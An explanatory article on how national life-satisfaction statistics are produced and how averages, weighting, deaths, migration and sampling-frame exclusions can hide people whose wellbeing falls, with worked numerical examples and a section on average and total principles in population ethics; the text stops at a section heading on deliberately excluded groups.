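# Averages, sampling frames and the people that population wellbeing statistics hide

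## How a national wellbeing figure is made

National wellbeing statistics describe how the people of a country rate their own lives. A statistical office or polling company asks a sample of residents a short question that they answer with a number, then calculates the average and, often, the share of people who gave a low answer. Governments use the results to complement gross domestic product (GDP), which measures economic output. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly high-income states, reports in the second edition of its guidelines on the subject that close to 90% of its members now ask about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys.

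The United Kingdom is a useful example because its statistics agency, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), documents most steps of its method. ONS launched its national wellbeing programme in November 2010 and held a public debate on what matters to people, which drew over 34,000 responses, according to its *UK Measures of National Well-being framework user guide* (2026). ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives the latest results. Average life satisfaction among UK adults was 7.5 out of 10 in January to March 2026, and 5.0% of adults reported low satisfaction. The average was 7.7 in the same quarter of 2019, before the pandemic, and 7.3 in the same quarter of 2021.

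### The questions

Since April 2011, ONS has asked four wellbeing questions in the Annual Population Survey, a large household survey mostly about work. ONS's *Personal well-being in the UK QMI* (2025) (QMI stands for quality and methodology information) gives the life satisfaction question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer with a number from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"), and that number is their life satisfaction score. The other three questions also use a 0 to 10 scale and ask how worthwhile people find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday.

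The four questions take about a minute and a half to ask, according to ONS's *Personal well-being user guide*. Interviewers ask them straight after collecting the basic facts about the household, so that discussing jobs or health does not influence the answers. ONS never combines the four answers into one score, because it regards a considered judgement of one's life, a sense of purpose and yesterday's mood as separate things.

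International rankings mostly rest on a different question, the Cantril ladder, named after the researcher Hadley Cantril. The interviewer asks people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they stand on now. The polling company Gallup asks this in its World Poll, and the annual World Happiness Report ranks countries on the answers to this single question. The report's editors like the wording because it mentions neither happiness nor satisfaction, which makes it easier to translate. The ladder and the UK question are similar, but a 7.5 on one is not equivalent to a 7.5 on the other because the two formats produce different distributions of answers and different country rankings.

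### What the figures are for

ONS lists four main uses for wellbeing figures: monitoring the nation's wellbeing, making policy, comparing countries, and letting people compare their own score with the national one.

ONS publishes seven headline measures for monitoring every quarter, including life satisfaction, GDP per head, self-reported health and trust in government. For life satisfaction, ONS chose to report the share of people with low satisfaction, to draw attention to those who are doing badly. Average life satisfaction appears in the accompanying data and, in the September 2026 release, in the commentary.

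Wellbeing figures have a more demanding use in policy appraisal, which *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for officials, defines as the process of assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach an objective. A 2021 supplement, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, covers where and how wellbeing can enter that process. A one-point change in one person's life satisfaction lasting one year is called a WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. *Measuring life satisfaction*, an account of the guidance by the British housing charity HACT, gives the recommended value of a WELLBY as £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At the standard rate, a scheme that raises ten people's life satisfaction by one point each for a year is worth £130,000 whether they started at 3 or at 8, before any further adjustment an analyst might make. In June 2026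 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the House of Commons that the new Green Book reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

Most newspaper readers will have seen wellbeing figures used to compare countries. The World Happiness Report pools three years of Gallup interviews to steady each country's average, so the score for 2025 covers 2023 to 2025 (Our World in Data, *Self-reported life satisfaction*, 2026). Pooling also lets a country stay in the ranking in a year when Gallup did no interviews there.

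### From a population to a set of answers

Each figure starts with a target population, which is everyone the statistic is meant to describe. For the UK figure, this is roughly all adults aged 16 and over. Statisticians can't interview them all, so they draw a random sample from a sampling frame, which is a list, or a procedure that serves as one. The people in the sample who take part are the respondents, and every later step uses their answers.

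In the UK the sampling frame is a list of addresses. ONS draws a random sample of them in a single stage and tries to interview every eligible person in each household. This design leaves out most communal establishments, such as care homes. In its methodology report on the Annual Population Survey, ONS (2026) reports a sample of about 80,000 households and 175,000 people for the year to September 2025. Fewer people answer the wellbeing questions, because under-16s are not asked them and nobody may answer them on another person's behalf. The dataset that ONS described in January 2025 had about 145,000 respondents but only around 90,000 valid sets of wellbeing answers. A quarterly figure like the 7.5 above is based on approximately 20,000 people. In its answers to frequently asked questions, ONS puts the refusal rate at around 1% for each of the four wellbeing questions.

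Gallup draws samples in more than 150 countries and areas, many of which have no usable list of addresses. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) describes how it samples people without one. Where interviewers go door to door, Gallup picks 100 to 125 small areas. In each, a supervisor chooses a starting point, and the interviewer walks from there, keeping to the right and trying every third household. If someone agrees to take part, the interviewer lists everyone in the household aged 15 or over, and a computer picks one of them. Where Gallup works by telephone, it dials random numbers or uses a representative list of numbers. It usually completes about 1,000 interviews per country per year.

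The sampling frame can be a register of addresses, a walking rule or a random-number generator. Each one determines, before anyone answers a question, who has a chance of being in the data.

### Weights

Respondents never match the country's population exactly, so statisticians correct for the differences with survey weights. A respondent's weight is the number of people in the population they stand for. The UK has roughly 55 million people aged 16 and over, so with 90,000 valid answers each respondent stands for about 600 people on average. In India, where Gallup interviewed 3,009 people in 2023, each respondent stood for an average of more than 300,000.

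Weights differ between respondents for two reasons. One is that people have unequal chances of selection. Gallup interviews a single person per household, so someone who lives alone is sure to be picked once the interviewer has their household, while someone who lives with three other adults has one chance in four. Gallup therefore gives the second person four times the weight at this step. The other reason is that some kinds of people take part less readily than others. Gallup adjusts its weights until the sample matches census totals for gender and age, and for education or socioeconomic status where reliable data exist. ONS matches its wellbeing sample to population totals for

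- region, age group and sex taken together,
- local authority,
- housing tenure (whether people own or rent),
- country of birth.

According to an older methodology report, ONS (2018), a person who gave no personal interview gets a wellbeing weight of zero. Adults of similar age, sex and area who did answer get a higher weight to compensate, so that the weights add up to the whole adult population. The weighted total therefore always looks complete, but it depends on the assumption that the missing people would have answered much like those who resemble them on the characteristics ONS can match.

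An invented population makes the arithmetic easier to see. Take 100 people, of whom 90 rate their lives at 8 and 10 rate them at 3. Suppose that the ten all live in one district, and that the survey's designers, who know how many people live where, want a closer look at it. They interview ten people from the rest of the country and five from the district. The plain average of the fifteen answers is

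$$\frac{10 \times 8 + 5 \times 3}{15} \approx 6.3,$$

which is far too low, because the district supplies a third of the interviews and only a tenth of the people. Each respondent from outside the district should stand for nine people (90 divided by 10), and each respondent from inside it for two (10 divided by 5). With those weights the average is

$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 + 5 \times 2 \times 3}{100} = \frac{720 + 30}{100} = 7.5,$$

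which is the right answer for all 100 people. The general formula, with $x_i$ for the score of respondent $i$ and $w_i$ for that respondent's weight, is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The correction works here because the designers know the size of the district. If the ten unhappy people had been scattered among the others and differed from them only in their scores, the designers could not have known in advance whose answers to weight.

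### Mean, standard deviation and headcount

The last step is to calculate a summary statistic. The most familiar one is the mean, which is the sum of everyone's scores divided by the number of people. For the example population, that is 750 divided by 100, or 7.5. Nobody in this population has that score. Ninety people score 8, half a point above the mean, and ten score 3, four and a half points below it.

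The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. With a mean of 7.5, the 90 people at 8 contribute 0.25 each, or 22.5 in total, and the 10 people at 3 contribute 20.25 each, or 202.5. The sum is 225, or 2.25 per person, so the standard deviation is 1.5. Squaring gives large distances a lot of influence, so a tenth of the population accounts for nine-tenths of the sum. A reader who sees only the 1.5 cannot tell whether it comes from a few people far below the mean or from a broad scatter on both sides.

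A headcount is the share of people whose score is below a fixed threshold. A threshold of 5 matches the UK practice of calling scores from 0 to 4 "low", and it gives the example population a headcount of 10%. In a real survey the headcount is also weighted. It is the sum of the weights of respondents below the threshold, divided by the sum of all the weights.

ONS publishes the mean alongside the share of people in each of four bands, from low to very high, because relying on averages alone "might mask important differences" in how people rate their wellbeing. The 2026 figures are a small example. The UK mean was still lower than in early 2019 by a statistically significant margin, but the share of people with low satisfaction was about the same. Whether the country appears to have recovered from the pandemic therefore depends on which measure one looks at.

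The example population happens to have the same mean as the UK in early 2026, 7.5, but twice the UK's share of people scoring below 5. It is also much simpler than any real country, where people use the whole scale.

### Where people can disappear

A person can drop out of the published figure, or out of sight within it, at several points along the way.

- **Frame:** someone who lives in a prison or a homeless hostel may have no chance of selection at all.
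- **Response:** someone whom the survey selects may refuse, never come to the door, or drop out between rounds.
- **Answer:** someone with advanced dementia may be unable to give a score, and a very young child certainly is.
- **Publication:** the members of a small group may all answer and still be too few for the statistical office to print a figure for them.
- **Threshold:** a headcount treats a person at 4 and a person at 0 alike.
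- **Mean:** even with perfect data on everybody, the gains of many people can outweigh the losses of a few.
- **Comparison over time:** people who die or leave the country take their scores out of the next figure with them.

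## How an average can rise while some people get worse off

Even if every adult in a country answers a survey, some losses will not show up in the average, because a mean adds everyone's changes together before dividing. If a million people each gain 0.1 points of life satisfaction and 50,000 others each lose 2 points, the gains and losses both total 100,000 points, and the mean for all 1.05 million people does not change. On a scale where people answer in whole numbers, an average gain of 0.1 can mean that one person in ten went up a step. A loss of 2 can take someone from 6, which ONS labels medium, to 4, which it labels low.

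The same thing can happen in the example population of 90 people at 8 and 10 people at 3. Suppose policy X raises the 90 from 8 to 8.4 and lowers the 10 from 3 to 2. The 90 gain 36 points in total and the 10 lose 10, so the sum of all scores rises from 750 to 776 and the mean from 7.5 to 7.76. At the Treasury's standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY, policy X is worth £338,000 for every year its effects last, before costs. A gain of just over 0.11 for each of the 90 would have offset the loss to the 10. Even if the 10 had fallen to 0, the mean would still have risen, to 7.56.

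The other two statistics don't reveal that anyone got worse off. The share of people below 5 is 10% before and after. The standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.92, but it would have risen by the same amount if the ten had stayed at 3 and the other 90 had risen to 9.4, leaving nobody worse off.

### Splitting a change by group

An analyst who suspects that a group is losing out can take the change in the mean apart. Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $m_g$ its mean score, with a superscript 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later one. The overall mean in each year is the sum of the group means, each multiplied by the group's share, so the change is

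$$\Delta M = \sum_g s_g^1 m_g^1 - \sum_g s_g^0 m_g^0.$$

Subtracting and adding $\sum_g s_g^0 m_g^1$, which is what the later mean would have been with the old shares, gives

$$\Delta M = \underbrace{\sum_g s_g^0 \,(m_g^1 - m_g^0)}_{\text{changes within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (s_g^1 - s_g^0)\, m_g^1}_{\text{changes in shares}}.$$

Under policy X nobody joins or leaves either group, so the second term is zero (the next section covers cases where it isn't). The first term is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.36 - 0.10 = 0.26$, and the loss now appears separately as the $-0.10$.

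Breaking an average down by group reveals the losses only if the analyst picks the right groups. Suppose that the 100 people are 50 men and 50 women, and that five of the ten unhappy people are men and five are women. Policy X then raises the mean for each sex by 0.26. A breakdown by sex hides the losses because gains outweigh them within each group, just as they do in the national figure.

### Young people in the United Kingdom

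Age is a useful way to group the UK data. *Deteriorating Mental Well-Being of the Young in the UK* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Bell, 2026) compares average answers to the Annual Population Survey in 2012–13 and 2022–24 for five age bands. The national averages for the starting year come from *How has UK wellbeing changed over time?* (O'Sullivan, 2024). The later ones come from ONS's *Personal well-being in the UK* (2023), which covers the year to March 2023 and so only part of 2022–24.

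| Age | Life satisfaction, start | End | Change | Happiness yesterday, start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 7.62 | 7.39 | −0.23 | 7.36 | 7.21 | −0.15 |
| 25–34 | 7.56 | 7.49 | −0.07 | 7.33 | 7.26 | −0.07 |
| 35–44 | 7.33 | 7.39 | +0.06 | 7.21 | 7.33 | +0.12 |
| 45–54 | 7.17 | 7.27 | +0.10 | 7.09 | 7.25 | +0.16 |
| 55–64 | 7.41 | 7.40 | −0.01 | 7.32 | 7.39 | +0.07 |
| All adults | 7.45 | 7.45 | 0.00 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

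National life satisfaction ended at its starting level and national happiness rose, but both fell among people under 25. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.23, almost as much as the national average fell in the first year of the pandemic (0.27, from 7.66 to 7.39). If under-25s are about an eighth of adults, their fall lowers the national average by only 0.03, and a rise of 0.03 among everyone else cancels it.

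The gap in life satisfaction between the highest and lowest of the five age bands also narrowed, from 0.45 points in 2012–13 to 0.22 in 2022–24, largely because young people started with the highest life satisfaction and theirs fell. Anyone tracking inequality between age groups would have recorded this as an improvement.

The level national average depends on the choice of years, because life satisfaction climbed to 7.71 in 2018/19 before it fell back. The table compares the under-25s of 2022 with those of 2012, most of whom had by then turned 30 or were about to, so it doesn't show whether any particular person's life got worse. Part of the trend may also come from changes in how surveys reach young people, which a later section discusses.

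Other measures show the same pattern more strongly. Average anxiety among under-25s rose from 2.81 to 3.44, the largest increase of the five age bands. Blanchflower and colleagues also used the Labour Force Survey, which asks separate questions about work and health, to track how many people name depression, bad nerves or anxiety as their main health problem. Among women who answered for themselves, this share stayed below about 5% at every age in 2012–2015. It reached 8.6% at age 25 in 2016–2019 and 13.8% at age 22 in 2020–2023. During this period, ONS reported that average life satisfaction and happiness in the year to March 2017 were the highest since it began measuring them in 2011. Young people may have become more willing to name depression, which would explain some of the rise, but hospital admissions of children for mental health concerns in England also rose by 65% between 2012–13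 and 2021–22.

Blanchflower and colleagues note that these trends are generally weaker in positive measures such as life satisfaction than in measures of distress. In the Scottish Health Survey, for example, the age pattern of psychological distress had changed completely by 2021, while that of life satisfaction had hardly changed. A government that tracks only life satisfaction is therefore using one of the less sensitive indicators of this decline.

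The decline extends beyond Britain, but not to every country. Blanchflower and Bryson found in earlier work that the young had become the least happy age group in 13 European countries, including the UK, and in Turkey, after declines since 2015. But in Spain, Greece, Italy and Portugal, life satisfaction rose as youth unemployment fell. There is much less evidence of a decline in developing countries.

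### Why the full distribution can still miss losers

A mean and standard deviation fully determine a bell curve, but life satisfaction answers don't follow one. *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2026) reports that Panasiuk, McCanny and Cheung (2025) found departures from a bell curve in every one of 148 countries. With a thousand or more answers on an eleven-point scale, a statistical test will almost always reject a perfect bell curve, so the size of the departures matters more than their detection.

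Wellbeing answers differ from a bell curve by enough to matter for people at the bottom. A bell curve with the example population's mean of 7.5 and standard deviation of 1.5 would put about 5% of people below 5 and another 5% above 10, the top of the scale. In fact, 10% of the example population are below 5 and nobody is above 10. Real UK answers have a long tail on the low side. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are that equals 0 for a bell curve, was between 1.8 and 2.6 in all ten annual surveys that O'Sullivan analysed. Barrington-Leigh documents that many people also round their answers to 0, 5 or 10, which produces spikes at those values.

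The share of people with very low wellbeing can also grow while the median barely changes. Blanchflower and colleagues give an example from a UK household survey that scores psychological distress from 0 to 36. Among people aged 18 to 70, the median score rose from 10 in 2009–2010 to 11 in 2020–2021. Over the same period, the share scoring 20 or more, which they call despair, rose from about 8% to 12%.

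One response is to publish the whole distribution. Hon (2023), in *Wellbeing Distributions*, argues for doing so alongside the familiar measures, on the grounds that any single number, including a measure of inequality, carries an implicit judgement about what is important. A pair of distributions does contain real information about losers. Let $F_0(t)$ and $F_1(t)$ be the shares of people who score $t$ or less before and after. If the population is the same both times, then

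$$\text{share of people who lost} \;\geq\; \max_t \,\bigl[F_1(t) - F_0(t)\bigr],$$

because the share at or below a score can't rise unless at least that many people drop past it. For policy X the share scoring 2 or less goes from 0 to 10%, so at least 10% of people lost, which here is the exact answer. In the UK, the share of adults scoring 4 or less rose from 5.1% to 5.7% between the years to March 2022 and March 2023, according to ONS. Leaving aside sampling error and people who died or arrived, at least 0.6% of adults, or roughly 330,000 people, must have fallen into the low band.

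But this is only a minimum, and the true number of losers can be much higher. Suppose that in the example population one person falls from 8 to 3 while another rises from 3 to 8. There are still 90 people at 8 and 10 at 3, so the mean, the standard deviation, the headcount and the histogram are unchanged, and the formula gives a minimum of zero losers. The same is true if all ten people at 3 trade places with ten people at 8. Ten of the 100 people have then each lost five of their eight points, and another ten have each gained five, but the published data show no change.

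To find these people, a survey has to question the same individuals more than once, as panel surveys do. The Annual Population Survey figures above can't identify them because they compare two largely different sets of people. *Illbeing Among the Young in Europe* (Blanchflower, Bryson and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel that questioned people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden fifteen times between 2020 and 2025. It finds that wellbeing rises with age, both when comparing people of different ages and when using the repeated answers to estimate each person's typical level. This makes it less likely that young people's low scores come from a few bad days or an odd sample in one round.

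Counting the people who got worse off in a panel survey is harder than it looks, because someone may say 8 one year and 7 the next with no real change in their life. Counting every drop as a loss gives far too high a number, while counting only large or lasting drops misses some people who did get worse off.

### The case for the mean

One good reason statistical offices still calculate the mean is that it counts everyone equally. A one-point gain adds the same amount whether it goes to a cabinet minister or a cleaner. The median is the score of the person in the middle, so the lowest-scoring 40% of people could all lose two points without moving it. It is also insensitive to small changes on an eleven-point scale. O'Sullivan reports a median life satisfaction of 7.5 in all ten surveys from 2012/13 to 2021/22, so the median doesn't show the pandemic's effect.

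The mean is also easy to estimate well. The standard deviation of UK life satisfaction is about 1.7, so a simple random sample of 20,000 people gives the national mean to within about 0.02 points, 19 times out of 20. Weighting makes the real margin somewhat wider. For a group that makes up an eighth of the sample, the margin is nearly three times as large, which is partly why a fall in one group takes longer to confirm than a fall in the whole country. The mean is also additive, which the split into group changes requires.

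The usual technical objection to using the mean is that the steps of the scale may not be equal. Sechel, in *The Share of Satisfied Individuals*, points out that measures based on the mean assume equal steps across the full range. They are also utilitarian, meaning that they judge a society by the sum of its members' welfare. ONS concedes that nobody can know whether the distance from 2 to 3 is the same as the distance from 6 to 7, but adds that several studies of what predicts wellbeing got similar results without the assumption. Those results are reassuring about using the mean to study what makes people satisfied, but much less so about using it to judge a policy that helps people at the top of the scale and hurts people at the bottom.

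Under policy X, the 90 gain 36 points in total and the 10 lose 10, so the policy lowers total welfare if a point lost near the bottom matters more than 3.6 times as much as a point gained near the top. There is some evidence that people value points at different parts of the scale unequally. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) estimated these values from people's choices about risks to their own lives and about inequality in society. It then calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual UK distribution. All four versions of the calculation gave a level below the actual mean of 7.45. The later section on ethical rules discusses whether it would be right to accept losses like those of the ten even if total welfare rose.

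If the steps are equal, there is another strong argument for using the mean. Total welfare is the mean multiplied by the number of people, so the mean rises exactly when the total does, as long as the figures being compared cover the same people. A government that wants the largest total can safely use the mean as its guide only under that condition.

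## How the figure rises when the population changes and lives do not

A country's adult population changes from year to year. Some people die, emigrate or move into care homes, while others turn 16 or arrive from abroad. Any of these events can change average life satisfaction even if nobody becomes more or less satisfied. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

Suppose that five of the ten low scorers leave the example population. The 90 people at 8 and the remaining 5 at 3 have a total score of 735, so the mean rises from 7.5 to 7.74, although nobody's life has improved. The headcount falls from 10% to 5.3% and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.1, so all three statistics look better. In the split by group from the previous section, the entire gain appears under changes in shares.

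More generally, if $k$ people with an average score of $r$ leave a population of $n$ people with mean $M$, the mean changes by

$$\frac{k}{n-k}\,(M - r).$$

Here that is 5/95 of 4.5, or 0.24. The mean rises whenever the leavers' average score is below it, even if they are fairly content. In the example population, the departure of a person at 7 also raises the mean slightly. A gain of 0.24 is nearly as large as the fall in the UK average in the first year of the pandemic, but it requires losing a twentieth of the population, all of them very dissatisfied.

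### Death

People with low life satisfaction die earlier. Hudomiet, Hurd and Rohwedder (2020), in *The Age Profile of Life-satisfaction After Age 65 in the U.S.*, used the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years and asks them to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied). Within two years, 4.4% of those who answered 4 or 5 had died, compared with 7.3% of the rest, a rate 66% higher.

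Some of this difference reflects poor health, which makes people both less satisfied and more likely to die. *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate*, a review, describes two studies that tried to separate the effect of dissatisfaction from that of poor health. In a Canadian sample of 73,904 adults, very dissatisfied people had 1.7 times the mortality risk of satisfied people after adjustment for many other characteristics, though the margin of error ran from about 1.2 to 2.5. In a German survey, the link disappeared once researchers adjusted for physical activity and people's own rating of their health. The composition effect doesn't depend on which study is right, because the average rises if dissatisfied people die sooner, whatever the cause.

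Over a short period the effect is small. At the American death rates, about 86 of the 90 people scoring 8 and 9.3 of the 10 people scoring 3 would still be alive after two years, and the mean would rise from 7.50 to 7.51. That rise is smaller than the sampling error of the UK's quarterly figure. It would probably be smaller still among all adults, whose death rates are lower than those of Americans over 50.

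However, the effect builds up at older ages. When Hudomiet and colleagues compared people of different ages, average satisfaction rose from 3.89 at age 65 to 3.96 at age 89. When they followed the same people from one interview to the next, satisfaction fell at nearly every age. Added together, these two-year changes amount to a decline from 3.91 at 65 to 3.52 at 89. Hudomiet and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to deaths and to people who stop answering. *The happy survivor* (2016), which analysed 4,458 adults aged 50 and over, found that life satisfaction does rise with age, but also that unequal death rates affect the height of the curve. Comparing living people of different ages is therefore a poor way to find out whether people typically become less satisfied in old age, which remains an open question.

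### Emigration and deportation

The effect of emigration is harder to predict. Moving abroad usually takes money and reasonable health, so emigrants may well be more satisfied than average, in which case their departure lowers the figure. People who leave because they can't find work or fear persecution may be less satisfied, and their departure would raise it. A survey that interviews different people each year can't show how satisfied emigrants were, because it has no earlier answers from them. The argument that emigration raises the figure therefore relies more on arithmetic than on survey evidence.

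With deportation, the government chooses who leaves. Suppose it deports five of the ten people at 3, and their life satisfaction falls to 1 in the country that receives them. The deporting country's mean still rises to 7.74, but the mean for the original 100 people, wherever they now live, falls to 7.4.

### Displacement and the Will Rogers effect

When poor residents have to move to another part of the same country, local averages can change even if the national average does not. For example, a district might have 20 residents, ten with a life satisfaction of 8 and ten with a life satisfaction of 3, giving a mean of 5.5. If landlords raise rents after a regeneration scheme, and five people at 3 move out and five at 8 move in, the mean rises to 6.75. An evaluator who multiplied this gain by 20 residents would report 25 WELLBYs a year, worth £325,000 at the Treasury's standard value, although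 nobody's satisfaction has changed.

Poorer people tend to be less satisfied, so displacement is likely to raise the average. Hudomiet and colleagues found that, among Americans aged 65 to 74, the wealthiest quarter scored 0.37 points higher than the least wealthy quarter on a five-step satisfaction scale.

When displaced people move from one area to another, average wellbeing can rise in both, so even a careful reader of the local figures may not notice the displacement. Suppose one area has scores of {8, 8, 5} and another has {3, 3}, with means of 7 and 3. If the person at 5 moves to the second area, the scores become {8, 8} and {3, 3, 5}, and the means rise to 8 and 3.67. The mean of all five people stays at 5.4. This is called the Will Rogers effect, after an American comedian who supposedly joked that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.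 It happens whenever someone moves from the area with the higher mean to the area with the lower mean and their score lies between the two.

If the move lowers this person's satisfaction from 5 to 4, the second area's mean still rises, from 3 to 3.33, while the mean for all five people falls to 5.2. A move in the opposite direction can lower both local means even when it makes the person more satisfied. If the areas start as {8, 8} and {3, 3, 5}, and the person at 5 moves to the happier area and rises to 7, the local means fall to 7.67 and 3, although one person has gained two points and nobody has lost any.

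Deporting a person whose life satisfaction is 5 from a country that averages 7 to one that averages 4 raises both national averages, as long as the person's score stays above 4. Migration in the other direction can lower both averages, even if the migrant's life gets much better. A country can therefore rise in a ranking of average life satisfaction by deporting people and fall by admitting migrants whose lives improve.

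### Moves into institutions

Someone who moves from a private home into a care home usually leaves the sampling frame of a household survey. Most such moves follow a decline in health, and health is closely related to life satisfaction. In the American data for ages 65 to 74, people in excellent health scored more than a full step above people in poor health, about three times the gap between the wealthiest and least wealthy quarters. A country's survey average should therefore be somewhat higher if more frail people move into care homes, and lower if they get help to stay in their own homes, even if they much prefer to stay.

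### Simpson's paradox

Composition effects can also hide a decline that affects everyone. Suppose five low scorers leave the example population and each of the 95 people who remain loses 0.1 points. The larger group falls from 8 to 7.9 and the smaller one from 3 to 2.9, but the overall mean rises from 7.5 to 7.64. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a trend found in each of them. The overall mean correctly describes how satisfied the current residents are compared with the earlier ones, but the group figures are a better guide to what happened to people's lives.

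### Average and total principles in population ethics

Philosophers meet the same problem when they compare outcomes in which different people exist. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) discusses the Average Principle, that other things being equal, it is better if people's lives go better on average. This principle seems to favour removing people who are below the average, or never creating them. Parfit points out that if it covers only people alive at a given time, as national wellbeing averages do, it implies that things would have been better if everyone except the best-off "had just dropped dead".

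One reply is to average over whole lives, so that a person who dies early still counts, usually with a worse life than they would otherwise have had. In an example from Grill (2023), *The Sum of Averages*, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime wellbeing of 90. A second person has a lifetime wellbeing of 50 if they live to 80, but 48 if they die at 70. The early death lowers the average over both lives from 70 to 69, as it should.

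The result changes if we average the wellbeing of the people alive each year and then add up the yearly averages. Without the early death, the average is 70 for all 80 years, which gives a total of 5,600. With it, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, which gives 5,730. The early death looks like an improvement because a below-average life drops out of the last ten averages. Anyone who judges a government by a series of annual wellbeing figures risks the same mistake.

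Grill's solution is to count each life only in the year it begins and then add up the averages for each birth year. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, show that the Will Rogers effect can still occur under this rule. In their example, two people with lifetime wellbeing of 21 and 31 are born in a first period and one person with 11 in a second, so the averages are 26 and 11. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone is one point worse off, the first period contains only a person at 30, and the second contains people at 10 and 20. The averages rise to 30 and 15, so Grill's rule ranks this outcome higher even though it is worse for all three people. This seems to me a decisive objection to using the rule as a general measure of progress.

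Averaging over whole lives also does not settle when it is good to create people. On the Average Principle, it is bad to have a child whose life would be good but slightly below average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* adds that, on this principle, any population with very good lives is worse than a single person whose life is slightly better. Partly for such reasons, few philosophers accept the principle.

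The main alternative, the Total Principle, adds up wellbeing instead of averaging it. When five people at 3 leave the example population, the total falls from 750 to 735, so their disappearance counts as a loss. But the principle also implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. If a score of 0.1 stood for a life barely worth living, 7,510 people at 0.1 would have a total of 751 and so rank above the example population.

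The total view also treats the disappearance of low scorers as a loss only if their lives count as positive. The figures above assume that life is not worth living below 0. If that point were 5, each person at 3 would contribute −2, and the total would rise from 250 to 260 when five of them disappeared. Answers to the life satisfaction question don't show where people place this point. Critical-level views deliberately set a similar threshold and give a life positive value only above it. This avoids some versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can make adding a decent life count as a loss.

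A third approach compares two outcomes only for the people who exist in both. This prevents the figure from rising because some people are absent, but it ignores the wellbeing of anyone who exists in only one outcome, which is a serious flaw in judging policies that affect births. The flaw matters less for a statistical office comparing two nearby years, since the people who died or left in between were there at the start.

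### Statistical repairs

The simplest fix is to publish a standardised average, which weights each group's later mean by its earlier share of the population. The split by group already used this figure as a step. If five low scorers leave and nobody else changes, the standardised mean is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, which correctly shows no improvement. In the Simpson's paradox case it is 7.4, which correctly shows a decline. Ordinary survey weights don't hold group shares fixed, because they match each year's sample to that year's population.

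Like the split by group, standardising works only if the analyst picks the right groups. Suppose the example population has 50 men and 50 women, with five low scorers of each sex, and the five who leave are all men. The men's mean rises to 8 and the women's stays at 7.5. Standardising by sex gives 7.75, slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected 7.74. Standardising can also remove real progress. If unemployed people find jobs and become happier, holding the unemployed share fixed removes the gain from their move into work.

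Panel surveys avoid the need to choose groups by following a cohort, and the American study shows how much difference this can make. But they measure change only among people who survive and keep answering. In the example population, a panel survey would find no change among the 95 people who stay and would miss whatever happened to the five who left.

Some economists have tried to include people who died early in measures of poverty. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) note that the death of a poor person reduces measured poverty. They propose counting everyone who would be alive today if they had lived to a normal age, such as 80. In their simplest version, each living person with a lifespan of $l$ years counts as 80/$l$ people, rounded up. If the 90 people in the example population live to 80 and the 10 live only to 50, each of the 10 counts twice,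 and the share of people below 5 rises from 10% to 18%. The rounding is crude, since a lifespan of 79 years gets the same weight as one of 40.

A harder problem is what level to assign to the dead. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) applied this kind of adjustment to old-age poverty in 11 European economies and found that its effect depends on the income they assigned to people who had died early. The same goes for life satisfaction. If five people at 3 die and the analyst keeps them in the data at 3, the mean stays at 7.5 and their deaths don't count as a loss. If the analyst enters them at 0, the mean falls to 7.35. A seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute proposes a poverty measure that assumes only that someone who died prematurely is no better off than a poor person. This assumption is modest, but it doesn't settle how much worse death is.

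Wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs) offer another way to count deaths, one that records them as losses instead of as a rise in the average. If 0 stands for being dead, a year of life at 3 is worth three WELLBYs. Five people at 3 who each lose 20 years of life then lose 300 WELLBYs, worth £3.9 million at the Treasury's standard value before discounting. But five people at 8 who lost the same number of years would lose 800 WELLBYs, so this method values saving a satisfied person's life far more highly than saving a dissatisfied person's. If 2 stands for being dead, the two losses are 100 and 600 WELLBYs, and the ratio rises from about 2.7 to 6. For people who emigrate or are deported, the calculation also needs their life satisfaction abroad, which a national survey doesn't collect.

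## People left out of the sampling frame

People left out of the sampling frame never have a chance of being selected, unlike those who could have been surveyed before they died, emigrated or moved into a care home. If the excluded people's life satisfaction differs from everyone else's, the published figure is wrong even when every selected person answers. Interviewing more people from the same frame doesn't correct this error, which is called coverage bias.

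Survey designers leave some of these people out on purpose and miss others because the frame is incomplete or out of date. Deliberate exclusion is easy to overlook because designers can define the target population as residents of private households, so people living elsewhere don't count as missing. Reports still tend to describe the results as being about "people". In *Why are some people missing from UK surveys?*, Lynn gives the example of the National Travel Survey. Its 2020 report states how many trips "people" made on average, although the survey leaves out everyone in barracks, prisons and nursing homes.

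### Groups that surveys exclude on purpose

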